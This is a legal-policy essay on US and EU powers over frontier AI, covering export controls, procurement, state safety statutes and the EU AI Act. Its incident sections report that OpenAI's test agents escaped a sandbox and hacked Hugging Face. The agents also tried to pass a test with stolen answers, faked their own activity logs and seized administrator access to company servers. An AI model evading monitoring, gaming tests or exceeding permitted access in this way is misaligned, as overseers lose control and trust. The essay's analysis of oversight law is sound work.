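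In November, Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. The Act gives nobody the power to appoint a chief executive, but one official said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, and nobody has reported an order.

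### Export controls and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can impose a licence requirement privately and immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

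On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with some safeguards removed. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

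The two sides disagree about the reason, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which account is right.

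Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the government let more than 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the restrictions, except those on foreign organisations' use of Mythos.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send questions over the internet and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as a release. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

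The department could answer that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on another model's replies, a process called distillation. It could also answer that a particular reply might count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. But the order covered the whole model, including every harmless reply. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that this suggests House members doubted existing law went that far.

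The 2018 Act rules out ordinary judicial review of licensing decisions, so a challenger has to show that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. The government lifted most of the restrictions a week later, so the case may end without a ruling.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judges rarely question the declaration, but they enforce the statute's limits. In 2020 they blocked Trump's ban on the video app TikTok, partly because the statute protects the exchange of "informational materials".

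A chatbot's answers may be informational materials too. According to Harvard Law Review, this is one reason the statute is an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export law. The statute also requires a foreign interest, so the president may have nothing to block if an American company trains a model in Texas for its own use, however dangerous the model is. The Biden administration used these powers more narrowly, proposing to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

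### Procurement law

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer, and can forbid its contractors to use the developer's products in government work. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in 2026, after a dispute described in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic had a $200 million contract but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

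He relied on two statutes, and courts ruled against him on the first and for him on the second. The first covers only the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. In August a federal judge in California held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not pose that risk, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. That ruling stands for now, though Anthropic has challenged it, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

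The majority had a reasonable concern, because an army needs to know that its software will work when a commander uses it. But if a built-in refusal can count as a security risk, a developer that wants government customers has a reason to build in fewer refusals, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that procurement law will make AI safer. The power also affects only sales to the government and its contractors, so Anthropic remained free to train whatever it liked.

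### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds only federal agencies. They must strengthen their own cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

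Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Slaughter and May says the White House shortened the period after industry objected. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, but the order creates no new crime, so prosecutors still have to prove intent.

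The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. The test is also limited to hacking, so a model that was weak at hacking but highly capable in virology would not qualify.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The two are legally consistent, because section 3(c) limits only the new framework and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. They are less consistent as policy. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review is now that companies have seen what else the government can do. A developer may fear that turning down a 30-day review will bring a letter like Anthropic's, and that fear could give the government more access than the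 order does.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a one-page promise. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. Each company agreed to four steps:

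1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive the reports.

This list is sensible and covers training, which many laws miss. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

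On 3 December, the companies told the White House that they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord provides no penalty for missing these deadlines.

Negligence law and the FTC's power to act against deception may still give the promise some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them.

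### The powers against the five questions

| Power | Acts before harm? | Reaches training and internal use? | Protects a public with no identified victim? | Obtains the developer's evidence? | Sanction matters when the loss exceeds the developer's assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes, at least through reports | Yes, if the president sees a defense need | Yes, on demand | Partly, since offenders risk up to a year in prison |
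| Export controls | Yes | Only where foreigners or transfers abroad are involved | Yes | Partly, through licence applications | Yes, they can take a model off the market |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes | Only with a foreign interest | Yes, against a foreign threat | Only about the transactions they cover | Yes, they can block business and freeze property |
| Procurement law | Yes | No | Mainly the government's own systems | Through contract terms | No, the developer loses sales |
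| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, against hacking | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House Accord | Yes, if the developer keeps its word | Yes, if the developer keeps its word | Yes | An auditor sees it, but the government need not | No |

In case A, an export order could keep a dangerous model from a foreign terrorist, but it gives no legal basis for keeping the model from an American one. The Fable order protected against both only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. If developers start checking nationality, the next order may let every American user keep access. An American could still forward the model's answers abroad, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out.

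In case B, nobody has reported a national security order against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which did far more to other people's computers than the flaw Anthropic described. In case C, the government could at least use the Defense Production Act to learn that a risky training run was under way, if a president restored Biden's reporting duty. Export controls would do little against a company that kept its model in the United States and let only Americans work on it.

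### Speed and accountability

The argument for these powers is that a security threat may cause harm before a hearing can be held. A method of getting past a model's safeguards can spread online in hours, and publicly explaining the danger could teach attackers how to use the method. The export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on this ground, arguing that the government should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. If officials were wrong about Fable, customers lost a product for less than three weeks, whereas waiting if the danger was real might have let somebody use it to attack a power grid.

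Critics reply that people outside the government could not tell which of these it was. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department did not publish the order or its reasons, or explain what would make the model safe enough. Other developers therefore did not learn what to fix. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and its quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts made its choice of target look suspicious.

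There is a strong case for acting quickly, but it doesn't justify as much secrecy as the government used. Officials can keep a flaw classified and still publish the standard a model has to meet. A judge can read classified evidence in private, and an order can expire after two weeks unless officials justify it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such standards. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Several bills would create a suspension power.

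A president can also choose not to use these powers. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, and his rule putting model weights under export control lasted four months, until May 2025. Developers plan training runs and data centres years ahead without knowing whether the next administration will demand their test results, shut down their models or leave them alone.

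## What do the new frontier AI statutes add?

President Trump ended Biden's reporting duty by executive order. To end SB 53, California's legislature would have to repeal it or Congress would have to override it, so developers can plan around it for years. The frontier rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also address the danger of the model itself, so they apply even without misused personal data, an injured claimant or a foreign customer. The three states mostly ask developers for information, and the break-ins of 2026 tested whether that information was enough.

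### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. But the statute sets no minimum standard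 for any of these measures. According to the California Assembly analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. A large developer must include the results of its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law).

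Developers need no transparency report for models used only inside the company. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval that the developer specifies, according to the office's page for these reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

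Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The statute also bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not every report of danger.

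Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on developers. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, hides a reportable incident or ignores its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

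### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

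The differences are mostly administrative. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement with its contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. The statement doesn't have to show that the model is safe, so this is a register rather than a licence. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that these companies will share the department's costs. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

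Illinois went further on verification. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this duty as the first of its kind. The law also regulates the auditors' access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its other duties start in January 2027. They include reporting incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

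The terms of access matter because a developer can otherwise decide what an outsider sees. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An auditor who accepted similar limits under SB 315 would probably miss the most important failures.

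Two California bills concern outside evaluators but would not require frontier developers to hire any. SB 813, whose outcome is still disputed, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would receive some protection in court in return. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency that would publish their names and take complaints about them. That would help discredit bad auditors, but a developer with no duty to be audited could choose not to hire one.

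### The EU's rules for systemic risk

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose systemic risk.

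Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The duty to reduce risks goes further than the American state laws, which require developers only to describe how they handle them.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It sends its safety framework and a report on each model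 to the Commission's AI Office, and normally brings in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and, if they are not enough, test the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore suspend a model's availability in the European market, but not its training in California.

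| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days, summarise internal risks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
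| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement; incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
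| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum EU fine is $1.95 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.0015 percent of that turnover, so the state would have to prove 1,950 separate violations to reach the EU figure. Suppose that following its own framework would make this developer postpone a model that brings in 1 percent of its revenue. A one-day delay would cost about $1.8 million, so a company that cared only about money would violate the framework and pay the fine.

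The comparison slightly overstates the EU fine, because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover, which may be far lower than the current figure for a fast-growing company. California also has another way to put pressure on a developer, because its attorney general could treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge for an injunction.

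### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

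The last of these counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

OpenAI's agents injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for a duty to report the attack. Within days of the attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined the elements of deception and concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) that OpenAI arguably had no such duty.

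It was unclear at the time whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had got round its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. METR's report in late August supplied some of the missing evidence. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, and faking a log is a clear attempt to subvert monitoring.

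SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test. The exception covers tests designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but that reading is too broad. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably doesn't apply.

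They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to prove. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster somewhat more possible, and an attack that caused little financial loss is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. But a frontier model had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded its developer's control, and California's definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. Hundreds of agents had also cooperated in doing it. OpenAI had a defensible reason not to report in July, but after METR's findings the argument for reporting was at least as strong as the argument against.

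The state took a different view. On 10 August, before METR published its report, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. No SB 53 report on the attack is publicly known, but developers file these reports confidentially. At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

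Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His argument is reasonable, because the vetoed bill counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident and did not require deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

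If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. The law's whistleblower section defines incidents more broadly and also counts thefts of weights that cause loss of property. An employee responsible for preventing such a theft would therefore qualify for protection, even though the company would not have to tell the state about the theft.

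### Was it reportable in Europe?

OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German website for software developers, where they left answers for one another. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says that four outside researchers documented this activity and that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI's report to journalists without saying when it had arrived. The Commission has not publicly confirmed a report on Hugging Face.

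*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The code of practice supports the first claim, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report it.

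The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach because of this exemption. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

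That reading lets the Commission investigate the attack, but the developer's duty to contain the model would begin only after containment had failed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a better basis. In them, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and expects developers to manage systemic risk from then on. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and they might not cover a model that the developer never intended to sell. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol alongside an unreleased model in the test. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the Commission could rely on OpenAI's duties for that model.

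The Commission used its new powers quickly, sending its first binding requests for information on 29 August, some about the safety and security of advanced models. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, after consulting a scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio. By mid-October it had found no violation and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI can point out that the attack ended about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

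### California turns to older law

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He is the only official who can enforce SB 53, but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute instead. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The last two allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but breaking an internal policy violates that statute only if the policy is part of the company's published framework.

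Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 such incidents public by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had not published about two-thirds of the known incidents. SB 53 had apparently not brought them to light, and investigators learned of them by asking. Bonta alleges that even then OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims.

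He wants an injunction and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $400,000, so the injunction matters much more than the money.

### Which gaps the statutes close

The frontier statutes help most before anyone has been injured. The nonprofit groups suing OpenAI have to argue that they lost money by responding to its conduct. An attorney general enforcing SB 53 needs to show only that a company failed to publish a required document or broke a promise, and the European Commission can investigate a model that has harmed no one. However, the American states can punish a company only for failing to publish or follow its plans, so they cannot reject a bad plan.

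The new statutes only partly cover training and internal use. California requires developers' frameworks to address risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights, which is more than consumer or product liability law requires. But the statute sets no safety standard for training runs, and its definition of an incident did not cover the most serious containment failure so far. The EU's rules are stronger as written, but their application to testing is uncertain.

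The authorities now receive some of the developers' evidence without asking. Most of it is summaries written by the companies, so the Illinois audits and the Commission's power to test models may prove more valuable than the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries if they agree to protect it.

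None of the fines comes close to the cost of a catastrophe, so the EU's power to order a model's withdrawal matters more. In case A, such an order could keep a model that helps with biological weapons off the European market, while California could only require the developer to disclose its test results, with redactions, and follow its own framework. In case C, officials could get an early warning under the statutes if the developer recognised the danger and recorded it. After control of a model is lost, California requires a report only if the model has caused injury or catastrophic damage, or has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

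### Developers set their own limits

A developer subject to SB 53 decides what counts as too dangerous and promises to respect that limit. This rewards vagueness, because a vague promise is harder to break. In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with a new release. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group that supported SB 53, replied that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Intelligibberish article is a thin source, and no court has examined the allegation.

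SB 53 also lets companies weaken their limits, as long as they publish and justify any material change. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

Defenders of self-written limits argue that in 2025 no legislator knew where to set them. They add that developers understand their models best, that publication lets outsiders compare developers' standards, and that a company that promises little has to do so in public. These are good reasons to let developers propose the limits, but not to deny regulators the power to reject them. The EU shows that a legislature can allow both, since signatories set their own acceptable level of risk but the AI Office can challenge it.

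### Computing power as a trigger

Engineers estimate how many operations it takes to train a model by multiplying the number of its parameters (adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU's threshold but just below California's. Training it on another 4 trillion tokens would put it over California's threshold too, but would hardly make it more dangerous.

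The computation thresholds also go out of date. Better training methods let a later model reach the same ability with less computation, and a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers. Companies can also get better results by running a finished model for longer on each question, and the thresholds don't count that computation. Training a specialised biological model may take far less computation than the thresholds specify.

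Still, a legislature has to separate a handful of companies from thousands of others before anyone has tested the models, and a computing-power threshold is an easy way to do so. Companies have little room to dispute the figure. The threshold works well enough for deciding who must carry out a safety assessment, provided somebody can correct misclassifications. The European Commission can designate models individually. In California, the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Until it does, a company that trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53.

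### Rules or principles

A duty to report within 72 hours is a rule, because anyone can tell whether a company has obeyed it. A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is a principle, which sets an aim and leaves the company to decide how to meet it. Rules are easier to enforce and fairer to the company, which knows what it has to do. But a legislature that had fixed a list of safety tests in 2023 would have written it for chatbots, and by 2026 developers could have passed every test while their agents broke into other companies' servers. Principles can cover dangers nobody has foreseen, but to enforce one, the regulator must first show what it required in a particular case, against a company with more experts and better information.

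SB 53 tries to solve this by making developers turn principles into rules for themselves, but compliance is hard to verify. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees independent verification as Illinois's main advance. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but if the company promised only "appropriate" tests, the auditor will have to decide what that means or accept the company's answer.

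New York's approach may work best over time, because its new office can replace broad duties with specific rules as evidence comes in, without waiting for another statute. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have this power so they can refine what developers must report. But officials can also write bad rules or change them with each governor. That risk seems worth taking for incident reporting, because an unnecessary question on a form does little damage.

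### Does transparency prevent anything?

A developer could publish an alarming risk assessment, follow its framework fully and still release the model without violating SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech, asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace of development and let outsiders verify it. They wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

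Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* makes the usual case for disclosure, that it builds the evidence for later laws. In 2026, news of OpenAI's break-ins led to investigations, lawsuits and proposals for new laws within months, which supports the general idea. But that news came from Hugging Face, outside researchers and OpenAI's voluntary statements. A law that requires most reports only after death or injury can't produce much evidence about near misses.

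A better definition would fix much of this. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. To keep the burden low, they would let companies report less urgent events periodically. They would also ask for more detail than SB 53's four items, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the developer took to notice.

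OpenAI asked for a narrower change in August, a month after the attack. It wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably leave out most of the activity on DseWiki, which anyone could edit, and an agent that took over OpenAI's own servers without touching anyone else's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents have already taken over the company's servers in this way, gaining administrator-level access to critical systems. That may be the incident a regulator would most want to hear about as an early sign of case C.

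## How should law treat a risk of extinction that nobody can measure?

If a developer reported that its agents had taken over its own servers, a regulator would learn that control had failed, but not how much the failure had raised the chance of extinction or how much it would be worth spending to prevent another. For road deaths and air pollution, governments decide how much to spend on prevention by multiplying the harm by its probability. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, and scholars disagree about what a legislature should do without it.

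### What makes extinction different

Most safety law improves through accidents, as aviation rules do after a crash. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so legislators have to base precautions on evidence from smaller failures, which may have different causes.

Compensation for extinction is also impossible, even from a developer with unlimited money. The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes this point about much smaller disasters in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in the AI systems that run aviation, killing at least as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and setting off a war. No payment could make up for those losses, so he argues that the only sensible course is to try to prevent them.

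Past frequency also can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction. Insurers can price house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, but humanity has never died out. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

### The price of a small risk

American agencies compare the cost of a safety rule with the "value of a statistical life". They estimate this value from the money people accept for taking small risks, often in wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for each expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

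The United States has about 330 million people. If each life is worth $10 million, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk that all of them die is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per person, which could justify shutting down an industry for a while. Changing only the probability, to one in a billion, reduces that value to $3.3 million, or one cent per person, which would barely pay for a small government office.

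The method has other faults. It values the whole US population at $3.3 quadrillion, roughly 100 times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay that amount. The prices people put on tiny risks don't scale up to near-certain death. The calculation also understates the loss by ignoring everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a lower threshold than extinction. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in the event.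 The programme would therefore save about 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million lives on average, which they round down to 181,500.

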